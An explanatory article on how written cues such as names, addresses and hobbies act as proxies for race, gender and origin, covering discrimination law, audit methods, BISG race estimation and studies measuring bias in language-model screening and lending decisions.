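# Proxies for race, region and gender in written text, and how language models use them

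## What is a proxy, and what does it mean to use one?

In the study of discrimination, a proxy is a piece of information that stands in for a trait such as race or sex because the two are correlated. Redlining is the classic American example: businesses refused service to certain neighbourhoods because of the racial or ethnic make-up of the people living there, so an address could settle the matter without anyone asking about race. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have widened the subject. They take in ordinary prose, and prose about a person tends to carry clues to race, gender and regional origin in several places at once. Here is an invented résumé that states none of these:

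> Marisol Reyes, Boyle Heights, Los Angeles. BA in accounting, California State University, Los Angeles, 2019. Accounts clerk at a building-supplies firm since 2019. Languages: English, Spanish. Captain of the high-school softball team. Dances with a folklórico group.

Most American readers would guess that Reyes is a Latina from Los Angeles, probably of Mexican descent. The forename is Spanish and feminine, and the surname is common among Hispanic Americans. Boyle Heights is a heavily Latino neighbourhood in Los Angeles, and folklórico is a Mexican dance tradition. Softball is a weaker clue to gender, useful only to a reader who knows that American high schools mostly run softball for girls and baseball for boys. The degree and the job bear on whether Reyes can keep accounts, though the university's name can also be a clue to background.

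A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids employers, lenders and others to base certain decisions on. The list varies by country. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American federal law on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not which part of the United States a person comes from. A *cue* is any piece of text that a reader could use to infer something about a person's group. Cues other than names and addresses, like the Spanish, the softball and the dancing, are *sociocultural markers*. A cue is a *proxy* when it stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated.

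Cues differ in *salience*, or how openly they point to a group. Membership of a Hispanic accountants' association identifies the group explicitly, while softball only hints at one. Cues also differ in *diagnosticity*, or how much more common they are inside the group than outside it. A highly diagnostic cue can still be a poor guide on its own. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, the odds that an applicant belongs to it are 5 to 95. A hobby that is ten times as common inside the group as outside raises those odds to 50 to 95, a probability of about 34%, so a reader who guessed that an applicant with the hobby was a member would be wrong about two times in three. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 500 to 95, or about 84%. Cues in real résumés overlap (people in a Spanish-speaking neighbourhood are more likely to speak Spanish), so each usually adds less than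 this, but several weak cues together can still reveal a group that none of them would reveal alone.

### Recoverable, used, unjustified

People who say that a program "uses a proxy for race" may mean that someone could infer race from the information the program receives, that the program's decision depends on that information, or that this dependence is wrong. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed earlier definitions and found that they differ in similar ways. For example, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation in the world, whereas "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does.

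*Recoverability* is how accurately a model or classifier can infer the group from a text that does not state it. Tschantz calls this property capacity and treats it as a matter of degree. Because of recoverability, hiding the protected characteristic achieves little. *Anonymisation*, the removal of names, addresses and other identifying fields before anyone judges a profile, would take two lines off Reyes's résumé but leave the Spanish and the folklórico. Legal scholars use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where other data still contain the deleted group membership. But recoverability is also easy to find, because variables can be associated in so many ways. In Tschantz's view, an auditor could therefore go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

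Showing that a person's group can be predicted from the data does little to show that a decision uses it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face recognition. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from the photographs in a data set, but that does not mean every program built on those photographs uses that ability to anyone's disadvantage. Use is causal, in the sense that a decision uses a cue if changing the cue would change the decision.

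Suppose three employers each run Reyes's résumé through a screening program. A hospital's program invites everyone with an accounting degree and three years' experience. Reyes's ethnicity can be inferred from the résumé in all three cases, but the hospital's program would give the same answer for any name, address or hobby. A tax office's program adds points for Spanish, and Reyes would drop off the shortlist without the word "Spanish". That program uses a cue to ethnicity, and the bonus works against applicants who are not Hispanic, most of whom speak no Spanish. But if most of the office's clients speak only Spanish, speaking it is part of the job. An insurer's program marks down applications that list Spanish for a back-office post in which all the work is in English. It also uses the cue, and it is hard to think of a work-related reason for doing so.

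The tax office would have a weaker case if only a few clients a year needed Spanish, even if the résumé and the program stayed the same. Because the justification depends on facts about the job, measuring the model alone cannot establish that a use is unjustified. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes software that separates measurement from judgment. One algorithm detects where a model uses a strong predictor of a protected class, a "normative judgment oracle" (in effect, a person) decides whether that use is acceptable, and another algorithm repairs the uses judged unacceptable.

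Researchers also disagree about how much the reason for a correlation matters. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, as described by Weerts and colleagues, reserve the term proxy discrimination for cases where the cue predicts the outcome because of its link with the protected characteristic. Their definition covers a car insurer whose model has no direct measure of careful driving and uses part-time work instead, which predicts fewer claims because women work part-time more often and drive more safely. It excludes a hiring program that rewards a wide vocabulary, even if religious applicants do worse under it. This example assumes that education widens vocabulary and also leads some people away from religion, so vocabulary would predict qualifications regardless of its link with religion. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply from outside, because in both cases changing the cue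 changes the decision.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law classifies discrimination differently. *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on hiring software from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, describes two kinds. *Disparate treatment* is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* requires no intent and arises when a neutral procedure disproportionately excludes a group and the employer cannot show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even an employer who can show this may lose if a comparably effective procedure would have excluded fewer members of the group. For example, a rule that applicants must live within five miles of the office would be neutral on its face but could have a large disparate impact in a segregated city.

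European Union law has a similar pair, direct and indirect discrimination, but distinguishes them differently. According to Weerts and colleagues, direct discrimination in the EU requires no intent and can almost never be justified. It can also include decisions based on some proxies. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision on grounds of sex, because the two are inextricably linked. Most cues in a résumé are much less closely linked to a protected trait. Many people who speak Spanish are not Hispanic, for example, so a European court would more likely treat a language rule as indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

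### The four-fifths rule

Investigators start from selection rates to judge whether a procedure excludes a group disproportionately. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected from it divided by the number who applied. In the EEOC's worked example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the White and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are therefore 60% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 50%. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 80% counts as a substantial difference and so as evidence of adverse impact. The test in the example falls well below that threshold, and at least 20 of the Black applicants would have had to advance for it to pass.

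The *callback gap* expresses the same figures as a difference, here 30 percentage points. The same gap can give very different ratios. Rates of 90% and 80% give a ratio of 89%, which passes the rule, while rates of 15% and 5% give a ratio of 33%, which fails. A selective employer can therefore fail the rule with a gap that would pass at an employer with higher callback rates.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the agency adopted in 1978, and it has always been a rule of thumb. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), a smaller difference may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. The rule's official standing is also in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared in June that the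 Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive portions. Researchers can keep using the ratio as a measure whatever its legal status.

The ratio does not show what caused the gap between groups. A ratio of 50% could come from a program that penalises a proxy, from a neutral requirement, or from a real difference in experience between the applicants. Tschantz points out that a model can even use a proxy and produce a gap between groups without the proxy causing the gap, because the gap comes from another part of the model.

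### Changing one thing at a time

A *correspondence audit* is an experiment that tests whether cues to a group cause different treatment. The investigator submits matched applications that differ only in those cues and compares the responses. Economists have long tested human employers this way, mostly by changing the applicant's name. Because the investigator writes the applications, they can control the experience and schooling listed for each group. A gap in responses too large to attribute to chance must then come from the cues.

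A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of a text that differ only in the cue being tested. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé under two names, so field experiments usually vary other details too and compare averages over many employers. With a language model, an auditor can test each version in a separate session, so the model's response to one isn't affected by the other. The auditor can also repeat the test as often as they like, which matters because a model may respond differently to the same text on different runs.

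Unlike ordinary statistics, causal analysis distinguishes between observing a cue and setting it. Pr(invite | Spanish) is the share of Spanish-speaking applicants whom a program invites, and Pr(invite | do(Spanish)) is the share it would invite if someone added Spanish to every résumé and changed nothing else. The first share also reflects whatever tends to go with speaking Spanish, such as age, neighbourhood or type of degree, while the second isolates the effect of the cue. The two generally differ, but Tschantz notes that they coincide when one fixes *all* of a model's inputs, which an auditor can do by controlling the whole text, including the instructions.

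Changing one line of a text can also miss effects that operate through other lines. Weerts and colleagues imagine a program that screens software engineers on their degree subject and years of programming experience. It gives experience a large weight and the subject almost none, so swapping the subject on a résumé would barely change the score. But people who study softwareengineering start programming earlier, so an applicant who had actually studied a different subject would have fewer years of experience and a lower score. Under a broader causal definition that includes this indirect effect, the program discriminates by subject. A counterfactual pair measures only the narrower, direct effect of the written cue on the model's output.

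After the swap, the résumé must also describe a believable person. If "Megan Larsen" replaces the name on Reyes's résumé, the text describes someone with a Scandinavian surname who dances folklórico in Boyle Heights. Such people exist, but a model might respond to the unusual combination, or infer the ethnicity from the remaining lines and ignore the name.

### Where language models come in

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. The term covers more than language models. Older résumé scanners look for keywords on a list, and other words have no effect. A language model receives the whole text, and it has been trained on a huge amount of other text in which certain names, places and pastimes go together with certain groups. Any phrase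 could in principle affect the result, and there is no postcode column to delete.

An employer might ask a model to score résumés out of ten, rank them, or summarise them for a human recruiter. A summary can matter as much as a score, because it may leave out the accounting degree but mention the dancing. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A cue is *verbalised* when the model gives it there as a reason for its decision, but a cue may change a decision without being verbalised.

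Models write profiles as well as read them. A model asked to invent a Mexican American accountant has to choose a name, a neighbourhood and a hobby, so it infers cues from the group instead of the group from cues. Tschantz mentions work by the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman on this reversed relation, in which a protected characteristic serves as the proxy for something else. The question is whether the cues are as common in the group as the model's choices suggest.

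In most of this research, words like "Hispanic" and "female" describe what a cue suggests. Marisol Reyes is an invented applicant, and an audit calls her Hispanic because readers associate the cues in her application with Hispanic people. A real person called Reyes might be Filipino or have taken the name by marriage, and many Black Americans have names that no reader would connect with any race. The selection rates in the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, come from employers' records of actual applicants. An audit's figure for "Black applicants" applies only to the particular names or hobbies the auditor chose. If few readers connect those cues with Black Americans, the audit may find almost no gap even when the decision-maker is heavily biased.

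## What does a personal name reveal?

Auditors change the name more often than any other cue because every application has one and changing it doesn't alter the qualifications. First names and surnames carry different information. American parents mostly choose different first names for girls and boys. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), for most first names, at least 95% of the people with the name are the same sex. Harley, Emerson and Quinn are among the few common names that split almost evenly.

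Surnames are often better evidence of ethnicity than first names because families pass them down, and they carry traces of the language the family once spoke. In the 2020 Census, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans cover 14.2% of that group, while the ten most common among White Americans cover 4.4% of theirs. The head of the Census Bureau's names project attributes the difference to the common Hispanic surnames coming from a single language.

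Surnames are much less informative about Black Americans, most of whom share theirs with large numbers of White Americans. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, counted only nine majority-Black surnames among the thousand most common. First names provide some of the missing information. Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018), in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, trained a program on voter records and found that adding the first name to the surname helped most in detecting African American names. But most Black parents don't choose distinctive names. In New York State between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% of Black children received a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did.

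Two ambiguous halves can still make a telling whole. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain first name are Black, as are 50% of those with a certain surname, in a country where 12.1% of the population is Black. If first names and surnames are independent of each other within each group, Bayes' rule gives

P(Black | first name, surname) ∝ P(Black | first name) × P(Black | surname) / P(Black).

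For "Black" the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.121, or 2.48. For "not Black" it is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.879, or 0.23. Scaling the two to add up to 1 gives a 92% probability that a person with both names is Black. Real names partly violate the independence assumption, since parents know the surname when they choose a first name.

### How researchers build a list

For first names, the classic source is birth records, which some American states tabulate by the mother's race and education. These records show which names were popular in a given year, but each set covers only one state. For surnames, researchers use census tables. The Census Bureau's 2020 tables, released in April 2026, also cover first names, for the first time since 1990. They contain every name that at least 100 people reported, about 156,600 surnames and 53,600 first names. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to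 Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, calculate that each table covers about nine in ten Americans. In the voter files of North Carolina and Florida, surnames too rare for the table are more common among Asian voters (16 to 18%) and Hispanic voters (10 to 12%) than among White voters (6 to 11%).

Those voter files are a third source, because several Southern states record the race each voter reports. Researchers have combined six of the files into a dictionary of about 136,000 first names. Non-citizens cannot register to vote, so the dictionary is probably weakest on recent immigrants.

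The researcher uses such a table to pick names that are both highly diagnostic and common. These aims conflict because many of the most distinctive names are rare. *ℓBISG* (2026), a method for estimating race from names, uses lists that its developers built in two ways, from the 2020 census tables and by asking a language model for suitable names.

An experiment that uses names to signal race depends on what readers infer from them, which birth records don't show. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the best-known audit of American employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, with 30 people per name. They discarded Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents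 did not recognise as such. Gaddis found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that signalled race by name. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused the 2004 list or another published one.

A survey of people is also the wrong test when a language model will process the names. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, chose names using an embedding model, which turns related texts into similar lists of numbers. He took frequent names from the voter dictionary and kept the 200 closest to phrases describing one group and furthest from phrases describing the others. These names give a strong signal, but they are likely to be more stereotypical than those of ordinary applicants.

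Researchers can also ask the models under test. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, showed four models a sample of their invented applications. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the White ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The applications also mentioned affiliations and languages, so the models would probably have done worse with names alone. In practice, a comparison of "Black" and "White" applications may compare a clear signal with almost none.

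### The human baseline

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent four invented résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They used nine first names for each combination of race and sex.

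Applications with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. The difference was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but the rate for Black names rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that chance could easily explain. Most individual employers showed no difference, because about 83% of advertisements produced no callbacks for anyone. White applicants did better at 8.4% of advertisements and Black applicants at 3.5%.

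In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) wanted to find out which companies discriminate, which required many applications to each one. Starting in 2019, they applied for entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms. They aimed to cover 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and to send eight applications for each job, in pairs of one Black name and one White name. For each combination of race and sex, they added ten first names to the nine from 2004. They took the new names from North Carolina speeding tickets, keeping only those where more than 90% of the people with the name were of one race. They combined the first names with surnames from the 2010 Census to make about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex.

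| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Response rate, White names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Response rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Lower rate divided by higher | 67% | 92% |

The first result fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes comfortably, mostly because the later experiment had a much higher response rate. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others. Their proportional gap is small for this kind of research. They cite a meta-analysis of recent American experiments in which White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants.

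The average hides large differences between firms. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An average over several language models could hide discrimination in both directions in the same way.

Researchers have continued to use the two name lists since the original experiments. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models names from both. Any weakness in the lists carries over to audits that reuse them.

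### A name signals more than race

The main objection to this research is that the names Lakisha and Emily signal more than race. In Massachusetts, 91.7% of babies with the White women's names used in the 2004 experiment had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of babies with the Black women's names and 70.2% of all Black baby girls. An employer who passed over Lakisha might have been reacting to a guess about her upbringing.

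To test whether employers were penalising a poor background, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names within each group. In that case, names given by better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. In all four groups the correlation was slightly negative, but not statistically significant. Of the Black women's names, Aisha was the one given by the best-educated mothers, yet it had the lowest callback rate of all, at 2.2%. Ebony had a higher rate (9.6%) than Emily (7.9%). But each correlation rests on eight or nine names, with about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, so the test could easily miss a real effect of class.

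The larger experiment offers better evidence on the same point. Kline and colleagues could not detect any differences in response rates between first names within a race and sex, and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. But each name appeared on only about 1,100 applications, so its response rate has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the racial gap itself. Pooling the names makes the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed modest effects of class.

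Both tests also assume that employers know which names go with which backgrounds. Most people have never seen a table of mothers' education by name, so the impression a name makes is what matters. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected about 152,000 impressions of 1,000 full names from 11,530 Americans. On average, respondents thought people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names. When the researchers stated the person's degree in one of the surveys, respondents still placed Black names in a lower social class than White names with the same degree, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

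Besides class, a name may suggest citizenship or age. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree et al., 2023) includes citizenship among these associations, which matters to an employer worried about work permits. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) points out that researchers who select names from the births of certain years seldom ask whether readers associate the names with those years. Anne has been in use for centuries, whereas Tamika dates mostly from the late 1960s and the 1970s, so a reader may picture people of different generations. The names in both field experiments come from people born between 1974 and 1979, who are now around 50, so they would look slightly out of place on the résumé of someone who graduated in 2025.

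Researchers have responded in several ways, the simplest of which is to use more names. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, use 40 first names for each of eight groups, and Keita and colleagues use at least 670 different full names per group in their applications. This prevents one unusual name from distorting the result, but it doesn't correct for a trait that most of a group's names share. If readers see Black names as lower in class on average, using a thousand of them instead of ten makes the estimate more precise but leaves the comparison just as biased.

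A large pool of names does let researchers compare names within a group. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola ran an audit with many aliases and used public records to check whether responses varied with socioeconomic background. They found no sign of this, which supports the usual reading of these experiments. But public records, like mothers' education, measure actual background, which may be a poor guide to what readers imagine.

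Validated lists also include ratings of how people perceive each name. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023), for example, has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them. These other ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, so an auditor can choose Black and White names that readers associate with the same social class.

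Names given mostly by Black mothers can differ widely in the mothers' education, as an example from Gaddis shows. In the New York birth records, about 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers of children named DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8% for Jabari. Replacing DaQuan with Jabari would seem to remove class from the comparison and leave race unchanged.

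Gaddis surveyed 7,881 people and found that they were less likely to perceive names as Black if highly educated Black mothers favoured them, such as Jalen and Nia, than if less educated Black mothers did, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. An auditor who matches names on class may therefore weaken the racial signal. If the racial gap then shrinks, it is hard to tell whether class had been causing it or whether fewer readers noticed that the applicant was Black.

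Ratings of perceived class mix two inferences. Some readers may infer a poor background directly from the sound of a name, which is a confound that an experiment should remove. Others may recognise the name as Black and then assume a poor background because they hold that belief about Black people. This is racial stereotyping, and an experiment that removes its effect will understate discrimination.

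An auditor of a hiring program can leave much of this unresolved. Experiments that randomly assign names to identical résumés show that a distinctively Black name changes the outcome, and real applicants with such names would face the same disadvantage whatever the program associates with the names. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effect of race alone is, or of how the program would treat a Black applicant named Joshua Miller.

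### Rare names and tokens

Language models introduce a further confound, which has no exact counterpart in human readers. A model receives a name as *tokens* rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these strings, which come from a fixed vocabulary derived from a large sample of text. Frequent strings have their own token, while the tokeniser builds rarer ones from fragments. Emily will often be a single token and Lakisha two or three, though the division depends on the model. The rarer name has also appeared less often in the training text, so the model has learned from fewer examples of how people use it.

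If a model then scores Lakisha below Emily, the cause could be race, or the model could be handling rare names differently because they are split into several tokens. An and Rudinger (2023), whom Keita and colleagues cite on this point, showed that the number of tokens in a name can itself change a model's results. Both models and tokenisers have changed since that work, so the size of the effect they found is weak evidence of its size today.

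Human employers might also be wary of unfamiliar names. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this and found that more common names did not consistently receive more callbacks. Many models' tokenisers are public, so an auditor can test a model more directly by comparing Black and White names with the same number of tokens and similar frequency, or by adding rare White names as a control. If Thaddeus does as badly as Lakisha, rarity is the more likely explanation. The names have to be matched again for each model with a different tokeniser. Adding more names does not remove the need for matching, since one group's names may be rarer on the whole.

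Even if rarity explained the entire gap, the applicants would be no better off. A program that marks down rare names marks down Black applicants more often if their names are rarer, and the spelling of a name doesn't affect anyone's ability to do a job.

### The signal depends on the country

Törnberg warns that his name signals are specific to the United States and may not carry over elsewhere. A reader in Berlin would probably take Mehmet Yılmaz for a man of Turkish descent and Stefan Müller for a man with no recent family history of migration. In Istanbul, Yılmaz is one of the most common surnames, and Müller would suggest a foreigner. An American list would not capture this contrast, because the census tables have no Turkish or Middle Eastern category and most Americans of Turkish descent count as White. What each part of a name reveals also varies. In Czech, a surname usually shows gender,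 so Mr Novák's daughter is Ms Nováková.

European researchers often focus less on race in the American sense than on migration. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* defines a person's origin as where they or their parents were born, and cautions that not every name signals this clearly. People born in the same country can also belong to ethnic groups with different languages and religions, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

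In India, a surname can indicate caste, the hereditary group a person is born into. The constitution prohibits discrimination based on caste. Many Indian readers would associate Sharma or Iyer with Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranking group, and Paswan or Jatav with Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable. But Kumar is common across castes, and many people in Tamil Nadu use a father's first name or an initial instead of a surname. The same surname can also belong to different communities in different regions, so local readers need to validate any list of Indian names.

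An American audit would classify both Sharma and Paswan as "Asian". If a model raised its score for one and lowered it for the other by the same amount, the group's average would not change, and the audit would show no gap.

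## What do place names and schools reveal?

An American's address is often better evidence than their surname that they are Black, because Black and White Americans still tend to live in different neighbourhoods. In *Metropolitan Segregation*, Logan and Stults (2021) used the 2020 Census to work out where the average member of each group lives across all metropolitan areas.

| Average neighbourhood of a resident who is | % White | % Black | % Hispanic | % Asian |
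|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Black | 34 | 41 | 17 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 34 | 12 | 45 | 8 |
| Asian | 44 | 10 | 19 | 25 |

A neighbourhood is a useful clue to race but rarely a conclusive one. It helps least with Asian Americans, who live, on average, in neighbourhoods with more White residents than Asian ones. Researchers often summarise segregation with the index of dissimilarity, the percentage of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly. The index for Black and White Americans fell from a peak of 79 to 55 in 2020. It is about 46 for Hispanic and White Americans and about 40 for Asian and White Americans.

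How much an address reveals also depends on the city. In metropolitan Detroit, the average Black resident lives in a census tract (a small area, typically of a few thousand people) that is three-quarters Black. Laredo, Texas, has the lowest segregation score of the 50 areas with the most Hispanic residents, yet more than 95% of its population is Hispanic. A street address there therefore reveals almost nothing about ethnicity beyond what the city's name does.

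Leaving the street and postcode off a résumé removes some cues to race, but in many places the name of the town is still one. In *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, Carlson, Logan and Won measured segregation between Black and White Americans, both between communities, such as a city and its suburbs or two different suburbs, and between neighbourhoods within a community. Segregation between communities became substantial only after 1950, and by 2020 it made up nearly half of all metropolitan segregation.

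### Redlining

Government agencies and lenders helped create this pattern. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation was a federal agency that refinanced mortgages during the Depression. Between 1935 and 1940 it recruited lenders, developers and appraisers in nearly 250 cities to colour maps by credit risk, as Harvard Kennedy School's *Mapping Inequality* describes. Red marked the areas they considered riskiest, and they commonly treated the presence of Black residents as a risk in itself. The word "redlining" is a reference to these maps.

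A lender who followed such a map would turn down White families in a red area along with their Black neighbours, a typical result of relying on a proxy. Historians disagree about how much the maps changed, since lenders had already avoided many of these areas before the maps were drawn. Segregation kept rising for another two decades and peaked around 1960, according to Carlson and colleagues. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968, and some recent laws mention postcodes specifically. Illinois, for example, forbids employers to use them as a proxy for protected groups.

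### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, so a regulator who wants to check a car-loan company for discrimination has to estimate applicants' race. The usual method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), first developed to study racial disparities in health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, used it in cases against car lenders from 2013. Xin, Hooker and Huang report in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering similar methods. These regulators rely on the same correlations to detect discrimination that make redlining possible.

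BISG applies Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation with a first name and a surname, but puts a place where the first name was:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The first factor comes from the census table of surnames. The second is the share of all people of a given race who live in the neighbourhood, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains.

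In an invented example, 50% of the people with a certain surname are Black, 45% are White and 5% belong to other groups. One person with that surname lives in a tract whose share of the country's Black residents is four times its share of the country's White residents and four times its share of everyone else.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the surname | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
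| Relative weight of the place | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Product divided by the total, 2.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The address raises the estimated probability that this person is Black from 0.50 to 0.80, but the neighbourhood need not be mostly Black. Suppose the country has 40 million Black residents, 200 million White residents and 90 million others. A tract with 1,600 Black residents, 2,000 White residents and 900 others would fit the example, because it holds 4 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of each other group. Only 36% of the tract's residents are Black. The surname figures already reflect that the country has many more White residents than Black ones, so an analyst who multiplied them by the tract's racial percentages would count that difference twice and get 0.46.

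### Where BISG goes wrong

*STRATA* (2025), which presents a competing method, puts BISG's error rate at 15.1% for voters in Florida. Some of the errors come from the census data, which has gaps in its surname tables and, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out, undercounts minority groups.

Other errors come from the formula, which assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. Relatives often live near each other, which breaks this assumption, and the broad census categories add to the problem. For example, Nguyen is probably much more common among Asian residents of Westminster, California, which has a large Vietnamese community, than among those of Daly City, which has a large Filipino one. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) proposes a correction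 that uses voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

Marriage can also make a surname misleading. If Marisol Reyes, the invented accountant, married a Mr Larsen and took his name, the surname on her résumé would be evidence of his ancestry. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared the predictions of a version of BISG that also uses first names with the race that voters in six Southern states reported. The method classified 64.8% of Asian men correctly but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. It was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

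Dasanaike then looked at women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The method recognised 10.9% of the Hispanic women from their current surname and 50.6% from their previous one. For Asian women the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. The married name therefore accounts for many of the errors, but even with the earlier surname the method missed about half of the Hispanic women and 60% of the Asian women.

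Such errors distort the gaps an auditor is trying to measure. Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, but 20% of the people BISG labels Black are White, and 5% of those it labels White are Black. If the errors are otherwise random, the approval rates will appear to be 79% and 64%, and the auditor will measure a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Xin and colleagues show in general terms how mislabelling blends the groups.

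But the errors are often not random. BISG is likely to mislabel a Black applicant who lives in a mostly White suburb, and such applicants may be richer than other Black applicants. Those it labels Black would then be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the gap would look too large. Studies of mortgage data have found both exaggerated and understated gaps. *STRATA* cites research in which proxy errors biased the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%. A BISG estimate is therefore better as a reason to investigate a lender than as a measure of how much the lender discriminates.

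### What happens when only the place changes

The text used to train language models contains a lot about who lives where, so they can link places to race without running BISG. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in reverse by telling seven models a home buyer's race and asking them to recommend ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. Even with no other information about the buyer, some models directed Black and White buyers in all four cities, and Hispanic buyers in three, towards areas where their own group was more common. This practice is known as steering, and the Fair Housing Act forbids estate agents to do it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, date from 2024 and early 2025. The amount of steering may have changed since then, but newer models probably still have the underlying associations.

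In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four models twice, once with its own neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

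Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly White one. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions, but when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version.

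These results are limited evidence of how models treat addresses, because the prompt contained no address, only the neighbourhood's relative income and the percentage of its residents who belonged to minorities. That percentage is a far more salient cue than a street name, from which a model would have to infer the neighbourhood's make-up. The models were also small ones from 2024. Lenders had rejected all of these applications in reality, so the sample probably contains many borderline cases, in which a small influence can change the outcome. The experiment does show that some models will count a neighbourhood's racial make-up against an applicant when the prompt states the minority percentage.

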